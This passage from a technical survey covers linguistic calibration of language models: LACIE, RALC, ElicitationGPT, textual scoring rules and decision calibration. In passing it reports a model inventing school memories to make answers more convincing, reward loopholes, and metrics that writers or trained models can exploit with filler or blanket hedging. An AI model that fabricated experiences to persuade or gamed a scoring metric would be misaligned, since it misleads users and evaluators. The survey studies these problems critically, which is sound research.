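The final step was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred response in each pair relative to the other. The researchers used 13,785 pairs, divided equally among five comparisons. One of the five prefers a wrong answer that the listener rejected to a right answer that the listener rejected, so a fifth of the pairs train the speaker to prefer wrong answers when both sound doubtful. LoVeC's reward had a similar loophole. These pairs seem to have done little damage, since the trained models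 were about as accurate as before, or slightly more so, on the questions they answered.

### Tone, detail and invented memories

The researchers prompted the listener to ignore its own knowledge and judge only the phrasing. When the speaker and listener were the same model, the listener still accepted most of the answers, so the researchers replaced the answer with a marker showing that it had been removed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) later found a related bias, in which models were more confident in their own responses than in identical answers from a user, whether or not the answers were right. Its milder remedy was to present the model's answer as if a user had written it.

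Because the answer is hidden, the listener can judge only the surrounding words. These include explicit signs of confidence, such as "I'm 100% sure", and implicit ones, such as an authoritative tone, extra detail or a personal story. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the original Mistral-7B correctly answered December and added that it remembered reading about the event in school. A language model has no school memories, but the story makes the answer more convincing. After training, the model gave the same answer with "Confidence: 100%" and the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh."

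Scoring acceptance can thus capture cues that a search for words like "probably" would miss. But it also rewards an invented memory that helps a right answer gain acceptance. The researchers found such memories both before and after training, and their method does nothing to make them true. They also warn that people may find the trained model's tone rude.

LACIE's listener can't see the answer, so it is even less like an ordinary reader than the readers in Band and colleagues' study, who ignored what they knew but did see the answer.

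### Results with the simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and tested them on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. AUROC here measures how well P separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Version | AUROC | ECE | Abstained | Right, all questions | Right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 0.54 | 0.15 | 1% | 55% | 59% |
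| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 25% | 45% | 60% |
| Llama3-8B | Original | 0.57 | 0.19 | 13% | 49% | 56% |
| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 35% | 39% | 61% |
| Llama3-70B | Original | 0.53 | 0.27 | 13% | 58% | 66% |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 33% | 46% | 69% |

Before training, the wording barely helped the listener tell right answers from wrong ones. Training with LACIE raised AUROC by an average of 20.7 points (a point is 0.01) and lowered ECE by an average of 7.8 points. Training the same models to prefer right answers, without using a listener, also raised AUROC, but it remained 13.3 points below LACIE's on average.

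The ECE figures are harder to interpret. The researchers left out abstentions, so the LACIE models were graded on fewer questions, and they weighted all confidence groups equally, regardless of size. P is also the probability that the listener accepts an answer, not the listener's forecast of whether it is right. If a listener with an action threshold of 0.6 believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right, they should accept it every time, which gives a P of 1, but a perfect ECE would require a P of 0.7.

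The improvement came with fewer right answers. The models learned to say "I don't know", mostly on harder questions, even though the training data contained no such responses. The original Mistral-7B had been right on 33% of the questions that the trained version declined, compared with 62% of the rest. For Llama3-70B the figures were 47% and 64%, so nearly half of its abstentions replaced a right answer. In one published example, the original Mistral-7B correctly named "Upside Down" as a number one single from a Diana Ross album, but the trained model replied that it was not familiar with her work. The versions of Llama3 already tuned for conversation abstained much less after LACIE training, on 8% and 5% of questions.

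Training Mistral-7B with LACIE reduced the number of wrong answers the listener accepted from about 250 to 109, but it also reduced the number of right answers accepted from about 370 to 252. If accepting an answer has the same payoffs as acting on a claim with threshold t, avoiding those mistakes makes up for losing the right answers only when t is above about 0.45. When t is above about 0.7, accepting the remaining answers loses on average even after training. LACIE therefore helped this listener most at intermediate stakes, although the training never specified any stakes.

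On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, judge models rated 27% of the original Mistral-7B's answers truthful, compared with 39% after training on correctness alone and 55% after LACIE. The informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90, partly because an answer such as "I don't know" generally scores zero. The gain in truthfulness suggests that the caution carried over to unfamiliar questions, but the test included no listener, so it does not measure whether listeners would accept the answers.

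### The test with human listeners

The researchers tested whether people would react as the simulated listener did. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions, half of which the original Mistral-7B had answered correctly. Five crowdworkers played a trivia game in which they decided whether to accept a teammate's answer, which came from either the original or the trained model. The researchers excluded answers that the workers already knew, leaving 79 from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

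The workers accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, a fall of 47%. They accepted almost the same number of right answers from each, 31 and 30. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) later found a similar drop in a puzzle task, where well-targeted hedges roughly halved people's acceptance of wrong moves.

Unlike training, the game had explicit stakes. Accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one earned 1 point, accepting a wrong one lost 1, and rejecting a right one lost 0.5. Scoring the workers' decisions by these rules gives the following totals:

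| Answers from | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Points | Points for rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31 | 32 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 23.5 |
| LACIE model | 30 | 17 | 7 | 24 | 33.5 | 22.5 |

The original model's wording misled the workers enough that they would have scored higher by rejecting all its answers. With the trained model's wording, they scored 11 points more than they would have by rejecting everything.

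With these stakes, accepting an answer scores better on average than rejecting it only if the answer has more than a 2/3.5, or about 57%, chance of being right. But the workers' instructions were to reject an answer if it was less than 50% likely to be right. These instructions conflict with the scoring for an answer with a 55% chance, where accepting earns 0.10 points on average and rejecting earns 0.175. The workers' pay did not depend on their scores.

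This is a better test of decisions than the human evaluation by Band and colleagues, whose crowdworkers saw the correct answer. But it used only five people, and each had to pass a trial that checked whether they accepted and rejected the expected answers, including some with clearly confident or clearly doubtful wording. The researchers also chose questions to cover the full range of the simulated listener's scores, so the answers varied more in tone than a typical set would. The workers did not see answers from the model trained on correctness alone, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from training with a listener.

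### One verdict or a full probability

Turning P into a verdict discards most of its detail. Two wrong answers with P at 0.05 and 0.65 both count as rejected, so LACIE scores them the same, although the second comes much closer to misleading the listener. It also scores right answers at 0.67 and 0.99 the same. The ideal speaker under this scheme needs only two tones, one for getting an answer accepted and one for getting it rejected. A listener with a higher threshold than the one used in training would need finer distinctions, and a listener who rejects an answer learns nothing about the alternatives.

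The lost detail also matters when several sources contribute to a decision. Suppose two advisers have independent evidence about a claim that starts at even odds, and each arrives at a probability of 0.6. If the threshold for accepting the claim is 0.66, both reject it. Their combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 0.69, which is enough to accept. Someone who hears only two rejections cannot tell this case from one in which both advisers are at 0.1. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simple model of AI agents with different information that exchanging unbiased probabilities can be strictly more powerful than exchanging proposed actions.

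A verdict is easier to obtain, however. People often decide whether to trust an answer without putting a number on it, and their verdict can reflect tone that is hard to translate into a percentage. The training is also simpler, because the researchers can prepare all the pairs in advance and don't need a surrogate reader to make forecasts from every new paragraph.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, compared LACIE with training on a full probability. Their method asks the model for a confidence percentage and minimises

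Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where qᵢ is the probability that the model prints the number i, and y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. This is the expected Brier score of the printed number. They retrained LACIE on three newer models and asked every model for a percentage. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC, averaged over five question sets.

| Model | Original | LACIE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28, 0.59 | 0.24, 0.62 | 0.11, 0.67 |
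| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38, 0.62 | 0.34, 0.65 | 0.29, 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.44, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.58 | 0.19, 0.68 |

LACIE improved on the original models, but ConfTuner improved more. The test gives ConfTuner an advantage because it involves no listener and ConfTuner directly trains the confidence number that the model prints. However, LACIE also did badly when the models rated their confidence as high, medium or low, with an average AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53. LACIE's gains may depend on cues that only appear in fuller answers.

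Li and colleagues also criticise LACIE for relying on a model's inaccurate judgement of which answers sound confident. If the aim is to influence a particular listener, that listener's reaction is the right thing to measure, so the criticism matters to the extent that people react differently from the model.

### Later training with listeners

Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, dropped the fixed ranking of outcomes and valued a hedge by its effect on a group's success. One AI agent passes a question to two helpers with different search tools. Each helper can search or rely on memory, and can mark its answer as firm or as a hedge. The first agent then chooses a final answer, and the whole group earns a reward if it is right, minus a penalty for each search. Training on the most successful exchanges made the agents better at deciding when to search and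 better calibrated in their hedges, including on two question sets they had not trained on.

They also analysed when such a reward should produce informative hedges. In a simplified game, each helper either searches and answers firmly or guesses and hedges, and the asker prefers a firm answer to a hedge. Suppose one helper is right 90% of the time after searching and the other 40%, either is right 30% of the time when guessing, and searching lowers a helper's payoff by 0.05. The only stable outcome is that the helper with the better search tool searches and the other hedges. If the second helper were right 85% of the time after searching, there would be two stable outcomes, and in one of them the helper with the better tool would hedge. The hedge would then reflect how the helpers had divided the work, and the asker could not use it to tell which had the better tool.

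The listener may need training too. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trained agents to state their confidence and trained the agent receiving their answers to act on it. Neither producing a confidence signal nor giving the receiving agent access to it was enough on its own.

An untrained language model can be a poor substitute for a human listener. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which estimates what readers learn from science news, found that a simple simulated reader was far too accurate and never answered "I don't know". Adding that option and having the model state probabilities brought its overall results much closer to those of human readers.

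*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trained its simulator on about 21,000 human decisions. Given a text and an explanation, the simulator predicts the probability of each possible decision, and this prediction supplies the reward for training an LLM to write new explanations. People who read the same words often decide differently, so treating one simulated verdict as everyone's would hide their disagreement. Even correctly predicting the majority decision for every text and explanation would match only 72.9% of individual decisions.

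## Turning wording into a probability that can be scored

A Brier score needs a probability, and "the medicine is probably safe" does not contain one. Band and colleagues avoided much of this problem because their model mostly wrote percentages, which their surrogate reader could use. Ordinary prose has to be converted to numbers another way. One option is a lexicon that pairs hedging phrases with probabilities. Another is a language model that reads the whole text and records the position the text expresses on each point, in a form that a scoring rule can grade.

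### A lexicon of hedges

The simplest lexicon would give each phrase one number, such as 0.7 for "probably", but people read the same phrase differently. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore give each phrase a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, with

mean m = α / (α + β) and variance = m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1).

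The sum α + β is the concentration, and a higher concentration means closer agreement. For example, with α = 5.83 and β = 2.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.15. Multiplying both parameters by ten leaves the mean at 0.7 and cuts the standard deviation to about 0.05.

The researchers built the lexicon in four steps:

1. Language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, listed phrases ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt".
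2. Another model wrote each phrase into 20 sentences, based on statements that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home".
3. Three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) each rated every sentence three times, from 0 to 100, for the confidence it expressed. This gave up to 180 ratings per phrase.
4. The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to the ratings by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α and β that make those ratings most probable.

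The 180 ratings come from three models, not 180 readers. Their spread combines differences between the sentences, differences between the models and random variation in a model's answers when it is asked again. A phrase could have a wide distribution because it suits some sentences badly, even if everyone agreed on what it meant in each sentence.

### Choosing words for a target confidence

Yeh and colleagues use the lexicon in reverse, to find words for a given level of confidence. Their system, RALC, starts with an answer and an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The estimate that worked best came from sampling 20 answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. If 15 of the 20 agree, the estimate is a Beta distribution with α = 15 and β = 5, which has a mean of 0.75.

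Models are often consistently wrong, so the system then corrects the mean m using

m′ = σ(w · logit(m) + b).

Here logit(m) is the logarithm of the odds m/(1 − m), and σ converts the result back to a probability. The concentration stays the same. The researchers chose w and b by comparing confidence with correctness on 30% of each question set, and kept the other 70% for testing.

To find suitable words, the system takes the 30 phrases whose means are closest to m′. It ranks them by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and keeps the five closest. A language model then rewrites the answer using those phrases as a guide.

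The table compares plain answers, answers from models told to hedge when unsure, and answers rewritten by RALC. Each cell gives ECE (adapted to distributions) and then AUROC, both averaged over five models.

| Question set | Plain answers | Told to hedge | RALC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.21, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.57 | 0.10, 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.32, 0.50 | 0.31, 0.52 | 0.13, 0.59 |
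| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.37, 0.61 | 0.35, 0.63 | 0.20, 0.66 |

RALC roughly halved the calibration error but improved AUROC less, as one would expect, because the correction mostly lowers confidence that was too high. The wording can separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the underlying estimate, which had an AUROC of about 0.65 on all three sets.

The three models that rated the phrases for the lexicon also rated the rewritten answers, so the test mainly shows that RALC can write for those models. Their instructions also required scores close to 100 for unhedged sentences, so plain answers started with high confidence by rule, much as Band and colleagues set confidence to 1 for a model that never hedged.

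### Ratings from people

Yeh and colleagues checked their three models against human ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.85. The human ratings came from Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. The models' instructions included examples from the same research, which makes the check easier to pass. The check compares average ratings, so it does not show whether the models' ratings differ from each other as much as people's do.

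Tao and colleagues collected the ratings because earlier work had relied on a survey of only 18 phrases. They had four language models write hedged answers at five levels of confidence, sampled 10,000 of these and paid five crowdworkers to rate each one from 0 to 100. They kept 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. To select them, they identified workers who reliably followed the instructions and, for each confidence level, dropped every rating more than one standard deviation from those workers' average. Their test set was the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings.

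This rule kept about a quarter of the other workers' ratings. It would have kept about two-thirds if those workers had rated like the reliable ones and the ratings had followed a bell curve. Some of the rejected ratings were careless, such as scores of 100 for a refusal to answer, but others may have come from careful people who read the hedge differently. The limits also depended on the confidence level that the writing model had been asked to express. If a model wrote a firm sentence when asked for a doubtful one, the rule would remove the ratings of people who read it as firm. The remaining ratings are useful for estimating a typical reading, but they probably understate how much readers disagree.

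The researchers also trained a small model to predict the average human rating of a sentence. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was about 7 points out of 100, compared with 13.5 for GPT-5 when asked directly. An interpreter's errors carry over into any score calculated from its ratings. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to whether the claim is true, GPT-5's would add about 0.018 to the Brier score and the small model's about 0.005.

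### What disagreement among readers costs

Real disagreement between readers has a similar effect. Suppose many people read the same claim and come away with different beliefs B, with mean m and variance s². If y is the outcome (1 or 0), as in the Brier score, each reader's error can be split into two parts:

B − y = (B − m) + (m − y).

Squaring this and averaging over readers gives

average of (B − y)² = s² + (m − y)².

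The cross term, 2(B − m)(m − y), averages to zero across readers because B − m does and m − y is the same for every reader of that claim. The average Brier score is therefore the score of the average belief plus the variance of beliefs, whether the claim is true or false.

If readers take "probably" as 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, their disagreement adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to their average Brier score. When the claim is true, that score is 0.1125, compared with 0.09 for readers who all take "70%" as 0.7. When it is false, the scores are 0.5125 and 0.49. The added 0.0225 is more than twice the 0.01 by which selective hedging improved the Brier score over uniform hedging in the earlier example of 100 claims.

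RALC's method of choosing words has a related weakness. It matches the spread of its target, which comes from the number of sampled answers, to the spread of a phrase's ratings in the lexicon. It can therefore choose a phrase over another with the same mean that readers interpret more consistently, even though the chosen phrase has a worse expected Brier score.

Yeh and colleagues give the same formula for the Brier score, but they object that it penalizes disagreement even when the claim is wrong. They think a mistake that everyone firmly believes should count as worse than one that divides readers. Their proposed measure, Faithfulness Divergence, adds 1 to α if the claim is right or to β if it is wrong. It then uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, to calculate how far the distribution has moved, and multiplies the result by the concentration. Lower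 scores are better, and a distribution concentrated on the wrong side gets a high score.

The researchers say that this measure is a diagnostic, not a proper scoring rule. When readers agree closely on a belief q, the score approaches (1 − q)/(2q) for a true claim and q/(2(1 − q)) for a false one, and lower scores are better. If a claim has a 90% chance of being true, wording that every reader takes as 0.9 has an expected score of 0.50, while wording that every reader takes as 0.75 has an expected score of 0.30. The measure therefore favours underconfidence. It also does not reward resolution among calibrated beliefs, because the expected score is always one half when q equals the true probability.

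### When a number is no better than a phrase

The 0.0225 is an argument for writing "70%" only if the number is about as accurate as the average reading of the phrase. For a claim with true probability p, a phrase beats a number n that everyone adopts when

(m − p)² + s² < (n − p)².

Suppose an overconfident model writes "90%" on claims that are true 70% of the time. The number adds 0.04 to the lowest possible expected score, while a phrase that readers take as 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, adds only 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025. Numbers from real models can be badly calibrated in this way. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's stated numbers had a higher ECE than its hedges on two of three question sets (0.32 against 0.21, and 0.33 against 0.23), but the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better on both of those sets.

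Readers may also not adopt the number. Someone who distrusts chatbots might lower "70%" to 0.5 while someone else takes it at face value, so numbers can produce disagreement too. Only the reduction in variance in readers' probabilities, relative to the other wording, counts in favour of the number. Yeh and colleagues prefer words, partly because they argue that people find it hard to reason accurately with numerical probabilities.

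Some disagreement among readers is worth keeping because it reflects what some of them know. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true on the model's information. If half the readers already know the answer and the rest believe 0.7, the average expected Brier score is 0.105. If the text persuades everyone to adopt 0.7, the score worsens to 0.21. The variance formula still holds, but the average belief was closer to the truth before the knowledgeable readers switched to 0.7.

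The penalty for disagreement among readers also depends on using squared error. Disagreement changes decisions only when it puts beliefs on different sides of an action threshold, and it can help if the average belief is on the wrong side. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true and acting is worthwhile above 75%. Readers who all believe 70% miss a worthwhile action, but if the group has the same average with beliefs on both sides of the threshold, some readers take it.

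### Reading a review as a set of verdicts

A lexicon works for a single hedged answer, but a longer text makes many claims and leaves other questions open. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses a language model to turn such a text into a list of verdicts. Its examples come from university courses where students review each other's homework, and an instructor's review of the same homework serves as the truth.

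The method has four steps:

1. The language model reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions to one assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
2. It marks each instructor review as agreeing or disagreeing with each point. The share that agree becomes the prior for that point, written p.
3. It marks the student's review in the same way, with "not mentioned" as a third option.
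4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's verdicts with the instructor's, treating silence as a belief equal to the prior.

A score for text is proper if a writer can't raise her expected score by writing something other than what she believes. The score needs this property because a student who wants a good mark may otherwise invent comments or guess at common mistakes. The same concern applies to a language model trained to maximise a score.

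The rule that Wu and Hartline use for each point is called V-shaped, and it pays more for a correct verdict that the prior makes surprising. When p is at most one half, the scores are:

- 1 for correctly agreeing, and ½ − p/(2(1 − p)) for wrongly agreeing;
- ½ + p/(2(1 − p)) for correctly disagreeing, and 0 for wrongly disagreeing;
- ½ for silence.

(The paper's own list swaps the two scores for mistakes, which would make guessing profitable.) Suppose only 20% of submissions get a point right, so p = 0.2:

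| Student's review | Instructor agrees | Instructor disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1 | 0.375 |
| Disagrees | 0 | 0.625 |
| Does not mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who knows the prior but has not read the homework gains nothing by guessing. The expected score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5 for agreeing, 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 for disagreeing and 0.5 for staying silent. A student who checks the point and reports it correctly averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7.

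The guarantee depends on Wu and Hartline's know-it-or-not assumption, under which the writer either knows the truth on each point or knows only the prior. This may suit homework reviews, where students usually point to evidence, but it excludes partial confidence. A student who is 60% sure that a point is right expects a score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75 if she says so firmly. If she writes "probably right", she expects the same 0.75 when the language model counts that as agreement, but 0.5 when it counts it as no opinion, so hedging never raises her expected score and may lower it. For a text whose main purpose is to convey partial confidence, the interpreter would have to produce probabilities, and there would have to be a rule for scoring them.

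Wu and Hartline tested the method on 628 reviews by 59 students in three courses. They report that its scores agreed with the instructor's ranking of students more closely than scores based on the students' numerical reviews did. The text scores also matched students' overall course grades better than the instructor's marks for the reviews did. The result is promising, but the largest class had only 24 students. It shows that better students tend to get higher scores, but not that students who try to exploit the scores will fail.

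### When the interpreter makes mistakes

Wu and Hartline prove that the method is proper for know-it-or-not beliefs if the language model interprets every text perfectly.

The second allows any kind of mistake but covers only writers who have not looked at the homework. Such a writer can't tell which of the instructor's reviews hers will be compared with, so whatever verdicts the language model extracts from her text, even if she has tricked it, she is in effect guessing against the prior. No guess of that kind scores higher on average than saying nothing. A writer who has read the homework may score higher by distorting what she knows if the language model tends to misread certain phrasings.

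*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a less strict condition, which it credits to Wu and Hartline. The method stays proper if the interpreter reads the instructor's reviews perfectly and misreads any verdict in a student's review less than half the time. This works if the only possible mistake is to confuse agreement with disagreement, but it does not seem to be enough when silence is a third option. In the example above, suppose a student knows that the point is right, but the interpreter reads her agreement as disagreement 40% of the time. Saying what she knows earns 0.6 on average. If the interpreter also reads silence as agreement 40% of the time, saying nothing earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. She therefore scores higher by leaving out what she knows, even though both error rates are below one half.

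### Fitting the score to an instructor's marks

Many scoring rules are proper, and some reward things that nobody cares about, such as a student's comment on the length of a submission, which can be made without reading it closely. Wu and Hartline tried to address this by scoring only the two topics with the most points. Lu and colleagues instead searched for the proper rule whose scores come closest to the marks instructors gave the reviews.

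Their Aligned Scoring Rule has six adjustable values for each point, one for each combination of the student's three options and the instructor's two verdicts. A computer chooses the values that minimise the mean squared difference from the instructor's marks, while ensuring that a student who knows the truth scores no higher by giving the false verdict, and that a student who knows only the prior has no higher expected score from giving a verdict than from staying silent.

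Lu and colleagues applied this to 516 reviews from 22 assignments, with marks out of 10. The fitted rule had a mean squared error of 1.73 and a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's marks. The unfitted V-shaped rule had an error of 9.54 and a correlation of 0.29. Scale explains part of the gap in squared error, since giving every review the average mark produced an error of only 3.74, but it does not explain the difference in correlation.

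With only about 23 reviews per assignment, a rule with six values per point could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. The rule's fit can also improve even if its score doesn't depend on the student's review. For some points, the researchers found that the fitted score depended almost entirely on the instructor's verdict about the homework. Properness allows this because a score that ignores the student's text gives her no reason to lie, although it also gives her no reason to be informative.

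### Scores that writers can exploit

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) test separately whether metrics agree with human marks and whether they resist manipulation. They used seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, each with reference texts for comparison. In 37 tests they damaged the texts, for example by deleting every other sentence, and checked that the scores fell. In 30 others they changed the texts without adding information, for example by adding filler, strengthening every claim or hedging every claim, and checked that the scores did not rise.

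Many developers simply ask a language model to judge a text against a reference. The researchers compared such judges with metrics based on mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. Their best new metric splits the reference into statements and calculates

score = share of the matching reference's statements that the text supports − share of an unrelated reference's statements that it supports.

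A text that supports 6 of 10 statements in the right reference and 1 of 10 in an unrelated one scores 0.5. Adding vague praise that supports one more statement in each leaves the score at 0.5.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings, four datasets | Damage tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
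| Statement comparison, using Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Whole-text comparison, using Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |

The same model failed 20 of the 30 manipulation tests as a judge and none as part of the statement comparison, so the difference came from the design of the metric. However, the statement comparison agreed less with people than the judge did. A metric can also pass the manipulation tests by being insensitive, since a constant score would pass all 30. Insensitivity may partly explain how the whole-text comparison did on these tests, because it missed many cases of real damage. It is a less likely explanation for the statement comparison, which caught nearly all of those cases.

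The theory behind these metrics is that rewriting a text without new information about the reference can't increase the mutual information between the text and the reference. However, a language model only estimates that information. If its average estimate is always within ε of the true value, a manipulation can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. The estimates have to be that accurate for every manipulation a writer might use, including strange ones designed to confuse the interpreter, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is a strong condition. They tested a fixed set of manipulations, but a model trained against the metric could search for new ones.

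These metrics also differ from scores based on readers' beliefs because they treat uniform hedging as a manipulation. Putting "probably" on every claim adds no information about which claims are true, so it can't raise mutual information. But in the earlier example of 100 claims, it improved readers' Brier score by correcting their overconfidence. A reader who already knew that the model was right 80% of the time would have made that correction herself, so the extra "probably" wouldn't have helped her.

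## What calibrated beliefs guarantee to a decision maker

Most readers have no record of how often a model's claims turn out to be true, so they must act on whatever probabilities they hold after reading the text. If those probabilities are calibrated, then according to theory readers can safely treat them as correct, although the guarantee depends on the type of calibration and the decision.

### Decision calibration

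*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that supplies many hospitals with a model for diagnosing skin lesions. The hospitals offer different treatments and weigh mistakes differently, so the company cannot train the model on any one hospital's losses. Each hospital wants to know whether it can choose treatments as if the model's probabilities were correct.

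The property they propose is decision calibration. Let f be a forecast, L a loss function and δ a decision rule, which assigns an action to every forecast. Let y be the actual outcome and ŷ an imaginary outcome drawn at random from the forecast. The forecasts are decision calibrated for a set of losses if

average of L(δ(f), ŷ) = average of L(δ(f), y)

for every loss L in the set and every rule δ with the same actions that is optimal for some loss in the set. The left side is the loss that a hospital would expect from following the rule, which it can calculate from the forecasts alone. The right side is the loss it actually suffers.

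A decision maker whose loss is in the set gets two guarantees:

- Accurate loss estimation: if she takes the action that looks best under each forecast, her average loss is what the forecasts led her to expect.
- No regret: she would not do better on average by switching to a rule that is optimal for some other loss in the set.

The second guarantee follows from the definition, by which the loss she expects from her own rule, or from any other, equals that rule's actual loss. Her own rule's expected loss is no higher than any other rule's, because she chose the action with the lowest expected loss each time. Its actual loss is therefore no higher either.

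With weaker forms of calibration, a decision maker can misjudge how well an action will work and choose the wrong one. Suppose a doctor forecasts a 60% chance of Condition A, 30% of B and 10% of C for each of 100 patients, and 60 turn out to have A, 10 have B and 30 have C. Her forecasts have perfect confidence calibration, since her top answer is right 60% of the time. She has one drug that works for A and B and another that works for A and C. She picks the first, expecting it to fail for 10 patients, but it fails for 30, and the second would have failed for 10.

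Both guarantees hold only on average. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a hospital can rely on them for its patients as a group but can't promise them to any one patient. The guarantees also compare only rules that use the forecast alone, so a doctor who combines the forecast with her own examination may do better.

### Why limiting the number of actions helps

Distribution calibration requires that, among cases given the same forecast, each outcome occurs as often as the forecast says. It is equivalent to decision calibration for every possible loss. It is hard to check because each distinct forecast needs its own group of cases. With seven skin conditions and probabilities rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 8,008 possible forecasts. With 20 conditions there are about 20 million, and most would never occur twice in a realistic dataset.

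A hospital choosing between two treatments doesn't need every individual forecast to be accurate. Its decision rule divides the forecasts into two groups, one for each treatment, and its average loss depends only on how often each condition occurs in each group. If the average forecast in each group matches those frequencies, errors in individual forecasts cancel out when the hospital estimates its average loss.

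Different hospitals sort the forecasts differently, but the boundary between two piles is always a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, because the choice between two treatments depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities. Zhao and colleagues prove that forecasts are decision calibrated for all losses with K actions exactly when the averages match in every pile that such boundaries can create. The amount of data needed to check this to a chosen precision grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes.

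Their method for correcting a model repeatedly searches for the division into K piles with the largest mismatch, then shifts the forecasts in each pile by the average error there. It stops when no division has a mismatch above the chosen tolerance. Apart from sampling error, these corrections don't increase the squared error, so the method can't end up giving everyone the same average forecast unless the original model was no better than that.

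The researchers tested this on a skin-lesion classifier with about 90% accuracy. When the choice was whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much higher than the model predicted, but the two almost matched after the correction. The researchers also drew 500 random loss functions with three actions each. The gap between predicted and actual loss shrank within about five rounds, while the losses themselves fell only slightly. In this test, the correction mainly helped the hospital predict how its decisions would turn out, rather than make better ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the benefit was smaller and overfitting was a bigger problem.

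### When the predictor is a reader

Band and colleagues apply these results to text by replacing the classifier's output with the forecast f(x, z) that a reader makes from question x and text z. They prove that the reader gets both guarantees if her forecasts have a certain type of calibration, her loss belongs to the set that goes with that type, and the true answer does not depend on the query or the text once the question is fixed.

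| Calibration of the reader's forecasts | Decisions with both guarantees |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Giving an answer or saying "I don't know" |
| Classwise | Deciding whether one particular answer is true, or abstaining |
| Distribution | Any decision that depends on the answer |

In the first row, the loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and β for "I don't know", where β is any number from 0 to 1. Answering is worthwhile when the chance of error, 1 − p, is at most β, so the action threshold is t = 1 − β. Confidence calibration therefore protects a reader who either acts on her most likely answer or does not act, whatever her threshold. It does not protect the doctor choosing between two drugs, because her choice depends on the probabilities of B and C.

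The ECE figures in the linguistic calibration experiments support only the guarantee in the first row, because they measure confidence calibration. Training on readers' forecasts is meant to provide the guarantee in the last row, but the researchers acknowledge that distribution calibration is very difficult to achieve in practice.

The proof uses the independence assumption only at the end, to simplify the formulas. The same argument works without it if one averages over the questions, texts and answers that actually occur together. The comparison with other rules does require that the reader's action leave the answer unchanged. This condition may fail for a depositor deciding whether to join a bank run.

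Like linguistic calibration itself, the guarantee belongs to one reader, and someone who understands the same hedges differently may not have it.

### Calibration Decision Loss

Real forecasts are rarely calibrated exactly, so a reader needs to know how much she could lose by trusting imperfect ones. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure this for claims that are either true or false. To recalibrate a set of forecasts, one replaces each forecast with the share of claims that were true among those that received it. For any one decision, the loss from miscalibration is

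average payoff using the recalibrated forecasts − average payoff using the forecasts as they stand.

Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The payoffs need limits because doubling them would double the loss. CDL is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

In Hu and Wu's example, half the forecasts are 0.4 and the other half are 0.6, but the true rates are 0.2 and 0.8. The forecasts are underconfident, with an ECE of 0.2. Whether this hurts a reader depends on her action threshold t. Using the payoffs from earlier, where acting gains 1 if the claim is true and loses t/(1 − t) if it is false, the averages per claim are:

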